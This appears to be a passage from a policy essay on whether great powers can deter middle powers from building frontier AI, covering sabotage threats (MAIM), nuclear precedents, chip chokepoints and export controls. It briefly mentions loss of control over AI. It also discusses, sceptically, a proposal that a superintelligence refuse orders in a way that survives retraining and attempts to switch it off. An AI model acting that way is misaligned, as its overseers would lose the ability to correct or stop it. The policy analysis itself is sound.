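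India's largest commitment in this area is to manufacturing. In July 2026 the cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees (about $13 billion) for the semiconductor industry, twelve times the budget of the AI mission. The government cited economic growth, national security and technological leadership, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). The Pioneer's *Cabinet approves Rs 1.27 lakh crore ISM 2.0* (2026) adds that the government expects the programme to create jobs and bring in foreign chip companies and their technology. Foreign factories help employment more than independence, so economic motives seem to explain much of the decision.

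### Israel, South Korea, the Emirates and France

Israel emphasises military uses of AI, so it comes closest to being motivated by security alone, though its ambition to be an "AI superpower" suggests some national pride as well. Its military mostly needs specialised systems, which shows that a country with a strong security motive may still not train a frontier model.

South Korea also has security reasons to want its own model, since it faces a nuclear-armed neighbour and some of its people doubt American protection. Yet the public side of its AI programme is mainly industrial, with a contest among national models and a chip order shared with four companies. President Lee Jae-myung's stated goal is to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. The motives appear to be a mixture of economic policy, company interests and prestige. However, armed forces and intelligence services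 do not publish most of what they buy, so public budgets probably understate the security motive in every country.

The Emirates' choices are hard to explain as a search for independence, since the government accepted American conditions to get its chips. A Gulf state with oil money to invest has an obvious economic reason to accept them. Doing so also fits the security model, in which a weak state joins a strong one instead of arming itself. Prestige may have mattered more in 2023, when the very large Falcon 180B came out, but the country has since stopped trying to set size records, though it could have afforded to.

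In February 2025, President Macron presented France's €109 billion of AI investment as the equivalent of America's Stargate. The comparison and the headline total fit a prestige motive, but much of the money comes from outside investors who expect a return. In June 2026, Macron said that France and India were exploring closer cooperation on AI. *National Security vs AI Access* (Kapoor, 2026) reported his statement two days after the American cut-off. Seeking partners at that moment fits the security model, but one statement is weak evidence.

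### What a threat would do to each motive

If a state is building a frontier model because it feels insecure, a great power's threat to disable its data centres adds to that insecurity. The state has reason to stop only if someone also meets the need that led it to build, which for most middle powers would mean providing dependable access to good models and protection against rivals that have them.

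Debs and Monteiro divide the ways of keeping an ally non-nuclear into sticks and carrots. The main stick is a threat to withdraw protection, which works only on allies too weak to do without it. Stronger allies need the carrot of a firmer commitment. Nearly every middle power is weak when it comes to chips, so an American threat to cut off the supply would be serious. But Debs and Monteiro also argue that threats of abandonment are more believable when the two countries' interests differ, so a close ally may doubt that Washington would carry one out.

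A threat to cut off a country's AI access reminds every customer that its own access can be revoked, which is why many of them want their own models. By contrast, Washington could threaten to abandon South Korea in the 1970s without showing that American protection was useless to countries that obeyed.

India's experience in 2026 suggests that a promise of continued access only partly restores a state's trust once it has been damaged. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, wanted assurances against sudden cut-offs before India built models such as Anthropic's Claude into its public systems, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). New Delhi announced that Washington had pledged continued access (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*). Less than five months later, Indian officials were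 still considering a ban on foreign frontier models in critical departments.

A prestige motive may grow stronger under threat. A superpower's willingness to sabotage a country's model suggests that the model is worth having, and a leader who carries on can claim to be standing up for the nation. Ukraine could gain standing by giving up its nuclear weapons because most governments had come to regard new nuclear states as disreputable. National AI models carry no such stigma, and ministers are happy to launch them in public. A great power could still offer other kinds of status, such as a leading role in setting international AI standards.

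How a foreign threat affects domestic politics depends on who is in the governing coalition. AI companies and the ministries that fund them could use the threat to argue for a larger budget. If the threat were to cut trade, exporters and banks would have reason to oppose that spending, which is how Solingen explains Taiwan's retreat from nuclear weapons. Trade penalties should therefore work best on governments that favor foreign trade and investment, and the Emirates have already given up some business with China to keep their American chips.

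A government that mainly wants an economic return should be the easiest to dissuade. It can compare the expected profit from its own model with the price of using someone else's, and it may give up its own if it can get reliable access at a low price. It is also the least plausible target for sabotage, because the threatening country's own firms may have a stake in the project. An American attack on the Abu Dhabi campus, for example, would hit OpenAI's Stargate project.

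## Whether sabotage threats work against many entrants

Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM for rivals that can each ruin the other's AI projects. If Washington or Beijing threatened a French, Indian or Emirati project instead, the threat would run mostly one way. It would hold the entrant back only if six things were true:

1. The great power can see the project and tell roughly what it is for.
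2. It can stop the project at a cost it is willing to bear.
3. The entrant's leaders believe that it can and will.
4. They also believe that it will leave them alone if they comply.
5. The project is dangerous enough to justify sabotage.
6. The threat stays believable when several entrants test it at once.

If each premise had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all six holding would be about 26 percent. Some published objections to MAIM are weaker when the target is a smaller country, but others become more serious as the number of countries grows.

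### Seeing the project

In a critique in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold writes that an intelligence service may miss a rival's real breakthrough or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. In his example of a false alarm, China buys large numbers of advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, and Washington concludes that China is surging ahead. Chips and data centres are easier to track than new algorithms and more efficient use of data, which Arnold thinks could matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025 because it had needed much less infrastructure than American models.

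This kind of false alarm is a particular risk with entrants because many middle powers are building national cloud services. But Washington knows more about its partners' chips than about China's, since it approved the export of many of them and can ask to visit. Beijing has no such records and would have to judge a South Korean or Emirati site from outside.

AI also gives off no clear signal when it crosses a threshold. An essay for the Modern War Institute recounts how British and American aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive samples from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Even with this evidence, some senior American officials did not want to believe that their nuclear monopoly was over. According to the essay, there will probably be no comparable evidence when an AI system begins to improve itself.

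Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They propose improving visibility through inspections and other forms of verification. They also point to projections that fully automated AI research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. This is a good answer for two rivals who already fear each other, but a weaker one for an entrant such as France. The United States and France are not in a race that might lead to an attack anyway, so threatening France would create most of the danger that the inspections were supposed to reduce.

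Arnold also doubts that intelligence services can follow all the relevant laboratories. He counts at least a dozen in the United States and several more in Europe, including Mistral. Every entrant would add companies, ministries and suppliers for the services to follow.

### Stopping it at a bearable cost

In one of the earliest critiques of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr has since repeated the point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The objection mostly does not apply to an entrant, which may have one large data centre or a handful.

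In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the effects of sabotage would last, because the victim could rebuild, move its training elsewhere or put its chips underground. A great power with many sites could realistically do this. A South Korean project would struggle, because building a new data centre there is slow and frontier AI would have advanced a long way by the time it opened.

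The attack would have to come before training finished. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. Destroying the data centre after training would delay the entrant's next model, but the entrant would still have the one it had trained.

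Quiet methods such as hacking may not be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that cyberattacks have rarely had a large impact, even in wars involving the countries best at them. If hacking failed, the great power would have to give up or escalate. Delaney's escalation ladder includes hiring criminals to cut cables and assassinating researchers.

Fear of escalation is one of Delaney's main reasons for doubting that China would attack American projects. Most entrants could not hit back as hard as the United States, so an attacker should usually have less to fear from them. But France, India and Israel have nuclear weapons, and the United States has promised to defend France, Japan and South Korea. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre near Seoul would risk war with the United States. An American strike there would wreck the alliance with South Korea,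 so the projects that the United States could most easily reach are often those it would lose most by attacking.

### What the entrant has to believe

Mueller has since argued that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more to deterrence than the facts do (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). An entrant's leaders have good reasons to doubt a threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments regard training AI models as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM can restrain only governments that already believe in it. A government that wants a model for its hospitals and tax offices may not see why anyone would attack it.

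The entrant also needs to know what would provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney see no clear line, since a country can move towards superintelligence a little at a time. In a comment on their article, a co-author of the MAIM paper suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague lines can work too. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Talks and early, limited sabotage could make the line clearer.

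Each entrant would need its own talks, however, and limited sabotage fails as a warning if the engineers mistake it for a software fault. As Hendrycks and Khoja say, MAIM does not require the victim to know who was responsible, but the victim does have to realise that it was sabotaged.

Rehman and his colleagues raised another problem, that giving up a project costs a country about as much as losing it to sabotage. A government that expects to end up without a model either way may as well try to build one. How likely sabotage has to be therefore depends on what the country gets for stopping. In a simple model, it builds if:

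(1 − p) × V − C > q × A

V is the finished model's value to the country, C is the project's cost, and p is the chance that sabotage destroys it. A is the value of what the country keeps if it complies, such as access to foreign models, and q is the chance that the great power honours its promise to allow this. The formula assumes that a country that builds loses A in any case.

Suppose that V is 100, C is 30 and A is 40. If the government fully trusts the promise, a chance of sabotage above 30 percent is enough to deter it. If it thinks the great power is as likely to break the promise as to keep it, the chance must exceed 50 percent. If it does not believe the promise at all, the chance must exceed 70 percent.

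Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a country that refuses to stop. Such a country would have to spend money protecting its project, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. Both effects seem plausible, though neither keeps the country from becoming an entrant.

Making the promise believable is difficult. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two problems that also apply to promises made to entrants. AI may make the United States so powerful that it sees little harm to itself in breaking its word, and its intentions may change because new leaders take office or current ones change their minds. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. But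 Patell and Guest argue that a promise need not be completely believable. Rivals will be unsure whether AI can bring such dominance at all, so a modest increase in their confidence in the promise may be enough to prevent a war.

More entrants could make Washington's promises more believable. If Washington broke its word to India, every other entrant would notice, so Washington would have more to lose by cheating than it would with a single partner. Sabotaging a country that had complied would likewise weaken the promise to all the others.

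### Whether the project is dangerous enough

An entrant two years behind is unlikely to dominate anyone, so a great power would need another reason to attack it. The risk that the entrant would lose control of its AI is a better reason, but if the leaders had automated their own AI research two years earlier, they would find it hard to justify attacking South Korea for doing the same. Delaney similarly argues that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate, whereas an offer to limit both sides' projects would make a settlement more likely.

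The justification for threatening entrants is stronger if the great powers have also paused their own AI development. Barnett considers an international agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of compute. He thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be willing to enforce the limit on others. An entrant could also catch up while the great powers are paused, so threats against entrants make more sense during a pause than during a race.

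Sometimes a neighbour has the most reason to worry about a middle power's AI. The Modern War Institute essay discusses a scenario in which South Korea, which already plans to use conventional weapons against North Korea's forces, acquires much better AI for finding and tracking them. Pyongyang could reasonably see that as a threat to its survival even if the South Korean model was well behind the best American ones.

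### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced similar decisions about nuclear programmes since the Second World War. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states attacked nuclear sites in countries without a bomb. Most of these attacks, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, were part of a war already under way. Only a handful happened outside such wars.

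Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began a systematic study after Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, as they recall in Good Authority. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign-policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

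That last finding is hard to reconcile with some individual cases. China in the early 1960s met all three conditions, since it was a hostile autocracy that had fought the United States in Korea. President Kennedy seriously considered attacking its nuclear programme, with options including tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. American diplomats sounded out the Soviet government about helping in 1963, but it was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the following month. Fuhrmann says the expected military consequences were part of the reason the United States held back. The dataset counts attacks that governments considered and then dropped along with those they carried out, so fear of retaliation could prevent attacks without showing up in the results.

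In 1981 Israel bombed Osiraq, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq that international inspectors monitored. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. It destroyed the centrepiece of Iraq's nuclear programme, but scholars still disagree about how much it achieved. During the 1991 war, some Iraqi nuclear sites escaped damage, partly because the United States did not know about them.

In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he also thought that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor itself, and few foreign leaders condemned it. Both Iraq and Syria depended on a single main site, as an entrant with one large data centre would.

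Iran was a harder target. Before any attack, Fuhrmann listed six sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy and warned that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz in response. Israel and the United States attacked anyway in June 2025. Israel also killed Iranian nuclear scientists. Unlike after its earlier covert operations, it immediately claimed responsibility. Research described by Georgia Tech suggests that killing scientists may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and could make the country want a bomb more.

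One round of bombing did not end the campaign against Iran, even though Iran was much weaker than its attackers. Three months after the strikes, Hendrycks and Khoja still described American pre-emption of Iran as "ongoing". The United States and Israel attacked again in 2026, in a wider war during which Iran struck data centres in the Gulf.

In Fuhrmann's survey, the most important pattern for AI is that every country attacked before it had a bomb was undemocratic. Democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also considered building bombs or built them. Fuhrmann calls an American attack on British nuclear sites in the early 1950s "unthinkable". Most of the likely AI entrants are democracies, and the Gulf monarchies are American partners, so on this record Washington would be very unlikely to bomb any of them. China has fought India and has poor relations with several other entrants,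 but none of these countries is the kind of highly autocratic enemy that states have usually attacked.

The few precedents do not cover everything a great power might do to a data centre. A covert cyberattack on an ally's training run is easier to imagine than an air raid. Timing would still be a problem, because the peacetime raids that delayed nuclear programmes came well before a bomb was close, when an attack is hardest to justify. The AI equivalent would be sabotaging a data centre still under construction, when nobody could show what its owner meant to train there.

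### Many cases at once

Rehman and his colleagues feared that two superpowers scrutinising each other for signs of a breakthrough would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". More countries would mean more chances to misread one. Suppose that each watcher has a 2 percent chance every year of misreading a given harmless project and attacking it. Two rivals watching each other make two pairs of watcher and target, so the chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year is:

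1 − 0.98² ≈ 4 percent

If two great powers each watch ten entrants, there are twenty pairs:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent

Over five years, the chance of at least one mistaken attack on the entrants rises to 87 percent. The table also shows what happens if all twelve countries watch and can attack one another, and if each mistake is ten times less likely.

| Who watches whom | Pairs | Yearly risk at 2% per pair | Yearly risk at 0.2% per pair |
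|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals watch each other | 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| Two great powers watch ten entrants | 20 | 33% | 4% |
| All twelve watch one another | 132 | 93% | 23% |

These figures assume that one mistake doesn't make another more or less likely. But Washington and Beijing might both misread the same unusual building. If they always made the same mistakes about the same sites, the twenty pairs would count as ten, and the yearly risk would fall to 18 percent. When mistakes tend to happen together, a year without any attack is more likely, but a year that does have an attack is more likely to have several.

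The 2 percent figure is invented and probably too high for entrants, because a great power that believes an entrant is two years behind has time to wait for better information. If waiting made a mistaken attack on each entrant a tenth as likely, watching ten entrants would be about as risky as the original rivalry. The total risk therefore depends on how frightened the great powers are as well as on the number of entrants.

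The great powers could also face more real challenges than they can handle. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to let others track their chips. But if such states held enough untracked chips, the whole system could become unworkable.

Suppose a great power is able and politically willing to stop two projects a year. A country that builds alone can expect sabotage. If ten countries build at the same time and each is equally likely to be a target, the chance for each falls to 20 percent. In the earlier example, that is too low to deter any of them, even if they fully believe the threat. A threat could therefore work for years and then fail against everyone at once, when the entrants begin to expect each other to go ahead.

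| Criticism of MAIM | Against one weaker entrant | As entrants multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Watchers cannot see projects clearly | Easier to check an ally, harder to check a rival's partner | Gets worse |
| A watcher may attack a harmless project | Less likely while the entrant is behind | Gets worse quickly |
| Nobody knows where the line is | About the same | Gets worse, since each entrant needs its own talks |
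| Sabotage may not last | Weaker, since the entrant has few sites | No change for each project |
| The victim may retaliate | Usually weaker, except for nuclear states and allies | No change for each project |
| Superintelligence may not bring dominance | Stronger, since the entrant is behind | No change while entrants stay behind |
| Promises of restraint are hard to believe | Stronger, since the entrant has less leverage | Could go either way |

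Two of the RAND critics have since proposed strategies that avoid threats of sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to focus mainly on making their societies harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over restricting the pace of AI progress. They wrote with the great powers in mind, but resilience has an advantage when there are many entrants. A power grid that can withstand AI-assisted hacking is protected no matter which country trained the model, so it doesn't require the separate judgement about each entrant that a threat of sabotage does.

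## Whether middle powers can deter the great powers

Middle powers could make threats of their own, either to try to stop a superpower from building superintelligence or only to keep using its models and running their own affairs. Washington or Beijing would give up far less by granting continued access, so the same threat should be more likely to secure it.

### Second centres of decision

During the Cold War, Britain and France argued that a small nuclear force could help deter a large one. Moscow might decide that an American president would never risk New York to save Hamburg, but it would also have to predict what London and Paris would do. Strategists called these governments second centres of decision. Hoell breaks the argument into four claims. An adversary is more cautious when several governments can each decide to fire, and several scattered forces are harder to destroy in a first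 strike. The smaller ally can aim at targets that matter more to its region than to Washington, and it has some insurance if Washington abandons it.

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, rejected this reasoning at a NATO meeting in Athens on 5 May 1962. He told the allies that weak, independent nuclear forces were expensive, quickly became obsolete and were not credible deterrents. Using one against a major power's cities would be suicide, and using it against military targets would hardly affect the war. In a crisis, he thought, such a force was more likely to make its owner back down than to stop an aggressor. An aggressor that believed the owner might fire would also have a reason to destroy the force first. McNamara repeated the criticism publicly six weeks later in his "No Cities" speech. That December, however, President Kennedy agreed at Nassau to sell Britain missiles for its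 submarines.

McNamara's last two points are in tension, because a state has no need to strike first at a force it is sure will never be used. Both can be true only if the threat is too doubtful to deter an aggressor but still plausible enough that the aggressor can't ignore it.

Hoell thinks McNamara's criticisms would become more accurate if the United States withdrew its protection, because Britain and France designed their forces to operate alongside a much larger American one. Both countries are also small, and a British government study in 1955 suggested that ten hydrogen bombs could eliminate Britain. Hoell still thinks such forces are worth having. They only have to leave an aggressor uncertain enough that an attack looks dangerous, and he thinks they do so, imperfectly and at growing expense.

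Britain and France aimed their nuclear weapons at an enemy they shared with the United States, so Washington could eventually see some benefit in them. In AI, most middle powers would be trying to deter their own protector. They would still decide separately, however, as Britain and France did, so a superpower that needs Dutch machines, Korean memory and Japanese chemicals depends on the decisions of three governments.

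### A coalition to stop superintelligence

Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, share MAIM's premise that automated AI research could give one country a runaway lead. They expect the superpowers to race, with one of three results: one superpower dominates the world, a trailing superpower attacks the leader, or somebody loses control of the AI. A middle power cannot win this race or stop it alone, so it may make what they call a "Vassal's Wager", allying with one superpower and hoping for the best. The wager succeeds only if that superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war, and then respects its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to.

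In a follow-up paper, they propose that middle powers instead form a coalition to deter every country, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Any state could join. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population.

The population requirement is much harder for rich countries to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce about 30 percent of world output but have only about 9 percent of its people. The EU and India could narrowly meet both conditions by themselves. In practice, India or several other populous countries would decide whether the agreement started.

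Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider pursued dangerous AI research without accepting inspections, they would escalate together:

1. tighter export controls
2. sanctions on particular targets
3. broad embargoes
4. complete economic isolation
5. in extreme cases, a claimed right to use force, on the grounds that the research amounts to an armed attack.

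The agreement would tie each penalty to a red line in advance, so outsiders would know what to expect. Acting together would also spread any retaliation across the members. The hope is that each superpower eventually sees that it could badly damage the other by joining, and that the one still outside then gives in.

The inspections could follow those proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), but the United States and China would lead that agreement. MIRI, the authors' institute, argues that even a partial coalition can deter outsiders if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition that included the United States would come close to controlling all three, but one without it would lack most of the chip designs and the largest cloud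 companies.

The coalition's threat also weakens as the danger grows. While superintelligence looks distant, a superpower has little reason to endure an embargo to pursue it. Once its leaders think superintelligence is a few years away, they may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, as acknowledged in the proposal. The coalition would then have only force left to threaten, and McNamara's objection would apply again. Most members could not attack the United States or China effectively, and those with nuclear weapons would risk their own destruction by attacking.

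Members might also leave the coalition one at a time. Nagy's *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure* examines how Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada failed to resist American tariff threats together. It describes their position as a multiplayer prisoner's dilemma, in which all four would have done better by resisting jointly, but each could do better still by making its own deal. Washington could divide an AI coalition in a similar way, by giving access to models back to some countries and not others. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it exempted trusted partners from its restrictions on models in June 2026.

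One of the coalition's proposers has accepted that their first version did not address this kind of pressure, and suggests heavy penalties for members that leave. But a government under that pressure would then face threats from both sides. It would probably hold out only if its leaders believed that superintelligence endangered their country, even if an ally built it.

There are better precedents for unity. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) notes that the United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed its digital companies, but that the EU passed its privacy law and the AI Act over American opposition. EU members set their tariffs jointly, which makes separate trade deals difficult. In the crisis over Greenland, NATO allies stayed united against the United States and publicly considered retaliation, according to Lawfare. But that dispute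 was about an ally's territory, so nobody had to be persuaded that a line had been crossed, whereas governments could easily disagree about whether a training run had crossed one.

### What each country could withhold

A country has a chokepoint when it controls something other countries need and cannot easily get elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) finds that the chip supply chain depends on single suppliers at points in lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon) and design software. The design software is mostly American, so Washington could retaliate with chokepoints of its own.

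The value of a chokepoint depends on more than market share. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists other factors: the cost of switching, the time needed to approve a new supplier, existing stocks, and the time needed to build new capacity. A restriction can hurt immediately, but over time it encourages the target to find substitutes. The table gives rough judgements on the main candidates.

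| Source of leverage | How soon it takes effect | Cost to the country using it | How replaceable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces (France, Britain and others) | At once, but only as a last resort | Probably its own destruction | Not at all |
| Lithography machines (Netherlands) | Months if servicing stops, longer if only sales stop | Lost sales and American retaliation | Very hard for several years |
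| Advanced memory (South Korea) | Months, as stocks run out | A major export, and perhaps American protection | Partly, from the American company Micron |
| Chip materials (Japan) | Weeks to months | Modest lost sales, but possible retaliation | Gradually, one material at a time |
| Oil and gas (Gulf monarchies) | Days | Their main income | Fairly easily for the US, less so for China |
| Investment (Gulf monarchies) | Months | Lost returns and influence | Fairly easily |

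Amadori and colleagues think nuclear red lines in AI would have to be "hazy and terminal". A nuclear threat can't be carried out in small steps, as an embargo can, and there is no obvious point in AI research at which a French president would fire. Britain would also be threatening the country that supplies its missiles. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, still advises middle powers to keep nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, to strengthen their bargaining position, but does not recommend using them. Nuclear threats are more believable as a defence against conquest than as a way to stop a training run.

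The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Factories that already have these machines could keep using them, so a ban on sales would mainly limit future production. Withdrawing spare parts and engineers would do harm sooner. But most of the machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the harm would fall first on countries that a coalition of middle powers would have little reason to target. ASML makes the machines' light source in California, so the United States could also stop production of the machines. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell them to China, so it has already used much of this leverage over China.

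A memory embargo would work faster, since every new AI chip needs memory, but it would slow AI development rather than stop it. Suppose the embargo ended AI chip production, and the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for sales. After one year the superpowers would have 40 percent of the compute they would otherwise have had, and after two years 16 percent. Meanwhile, better methods would make existing chips about three times as useful each year, on the lower estimates. Effective compute would therefore grow threefold a year instead of 7.5-fold, which is a little over half the normal pace when counted in doublings. The slowdown would be greater if a chip shortage also held back the experiments that produce better methods.

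Japan has tried to apply pressure by restricting exports of materials. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. Korean factories kept running while companies found other suppliers and expanded domestic production. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. A wider embargo on Japanese materials would be harder to get around, but the target would respond in the same way. Amadori and colleagues expect superpowers to need only "a handful of years" to build domestic supply chains.

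Of the threats middle powers can make, threats to energy supplies take effect fastest. The Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* reports that oil prices rose at once when threats to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz increased. But an energy cutoff would hurt China and other middle powers more than the United States, which exports more oil and gas than it imports. Japan, South Korea and India depend heavily on the Gulf. Gulf governments could stop new investment in American AI companies without harming other middle powers, but those companies have many other investors, and the Gulf monarchies depend on the United States for their defence.

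Unlike ordinary sanctions, withholding chip inputs may work even if only one country does it. Suppose five countries each have an independent 70 percent chance of standing firm. A trade embargo that fails if any of them gives way has a 17 percent chance of lasting. If each instead controls an essential chip input, there is more than a 99 percent chance that at least one will keep withholding it. But a country that stands alone takes all the retaliation. South Korea, for example, would risk its alliance with the United States, and so would be much less likely to stand firm once the others had settled.

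### What the leverage could buy

The value of this leverage depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment describe four scenarios, based on how fast the frontier advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap or open alternatives. If the gap is large, fast progress leads to "Chokepoint World" and slower progress to "Tiered Access". If the gap is small, fast progress leads to "Transform or Die" and slower progress to "Adopt for Advantage".

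They think chokepoints help in almost every scenario, and help most when AI is the biggest threat to a middle power's standing. In Chokepoint World, the United States has the motive and the ability to keep its best models to itself, so a country needs some way to retaliate if it is cut off. Chatham House similarly recommends that middle powers become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. But fast AI progress leaves less time for an embargo to work, and better AI might help the United States replace what it had been buying.

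Forethought proposes a deal in which middle powers supply the United States with chips and chip-making equipment in return for access to frontier AI, and advises them not to try to build frontier models themselves. They would also host data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy, but be ready to supply China instead if Washington refused. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres, to use if the United States broke the deal. This would reverse the roles in MAIM, but Washington would have to agree while it still needed allied chips.

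As a fallback, Forethought suggests that middle powers demand that American superintelligence refuse to help crush other countries, though it has serious doubts about this idea. The refusal would have to survive retraining, new laws and attempts to switch the system off, so the United States would permanently give up some political and military control to AI. Outsiders would also find it very hard to verify that there was no way around the refusal.

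Critics think middle powers would give away their advantages long before they could use them as a deterrent. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) attacks proposals to combine Europe's industrial expertise with American frontier models, which she expects to leave Europe more captive. In a second article, *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, she objects that Europe is being told to make almost any concession for access, including on energy and planning for American cloud companies. Gideon Rachman describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026). Nagy argues that China is a false alternative for America's allies and, if so, this would undermine Forethought's main threat.

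Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should concentrate on adapting frontier AI to their own economies and governments. Forethought also favours adoption, because AI companies do not want to lose large customers. But adoption makes a cut-off more damaging for the customer as well as the company, and a hospital that loses its software suffers sooner than an AI company that loses one country's sales.

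Caffarra's criticism is strongest against concessions that a country cannot take back. Europe gains no further influence from a subsidy already paid, but a country that continues to supply machines or memory can threaten to stop. To carry out that threat, its government has to be able to do without American models for as long as the dispute lasts. A "good enough" reserve model is therefore useful for bargaining as well as for emergencies, because it gives the Netherlands or South Korea time for an embargo to work.

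## Controlled access to chips and models

Washington can also try to stop an entrant without attacking it, by blocking chip sales to it. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC manufactures the best of them in Taiwan. Blocking sales kills nobody, and Washington can reverse the decision. One regulation can cover dozens of countries, whereas sabotage needs a separate operation against each project. Controlling supply is therefore the main alternative to the threats behind MAIM.

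In January 2025 the US government wrote a global system for controlling access to chips, then dropped it four months later. Since then it has relied on deals with individual countries and on narrower rules aimed mostly at China. In June 2026 it also cut off foreign access to some models.

### How American law follows a chip abroad

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. Its rules cover a chip's first sale abroad, any later shipment to another country, and a transfer to a new user in the same country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover chips made abroad with American technology, even if the chips never enter the United States. TSMC therefore cannot ship an advanced Nvidia chip from Taiwan to a country for which the rules require a licence unless BIS grants one. BIS kept this worldwide reach when it rewrote its chip rules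 in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that few countries can make them and a serious programme needs a lot of them. But inspectors can tell from a sample whether uranium is suitable for a power station or a bomb, while no test of a chip shows what its owner will train. Uranium is also useful only to someone who physically has it, whereas a company can use chips on another continent over the internet.

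Chips go out of date much faster than uranium, so the supplier keeps leverage over the buyer after the sale. A country cut off after installing 100,000 chips would still have them, but if frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be 25 times larger after two years. Refusing further sales therefore works better against a country trying to keep up with the leaders than against one that wants a fixed level of dangerous capability.

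### The Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes its three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips freely, China and other countries under an American arms embargo were effectively banned from buying them, and all other countries could buy them subject to caps and security conditions.

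The Framework put several likely entrants in its top tier, including France, South Korea, Japan, Britain and Canada, so it would have done nothing to stop a French frontier model. It put India, Israel and the Gulf monarchies in the middle tier.

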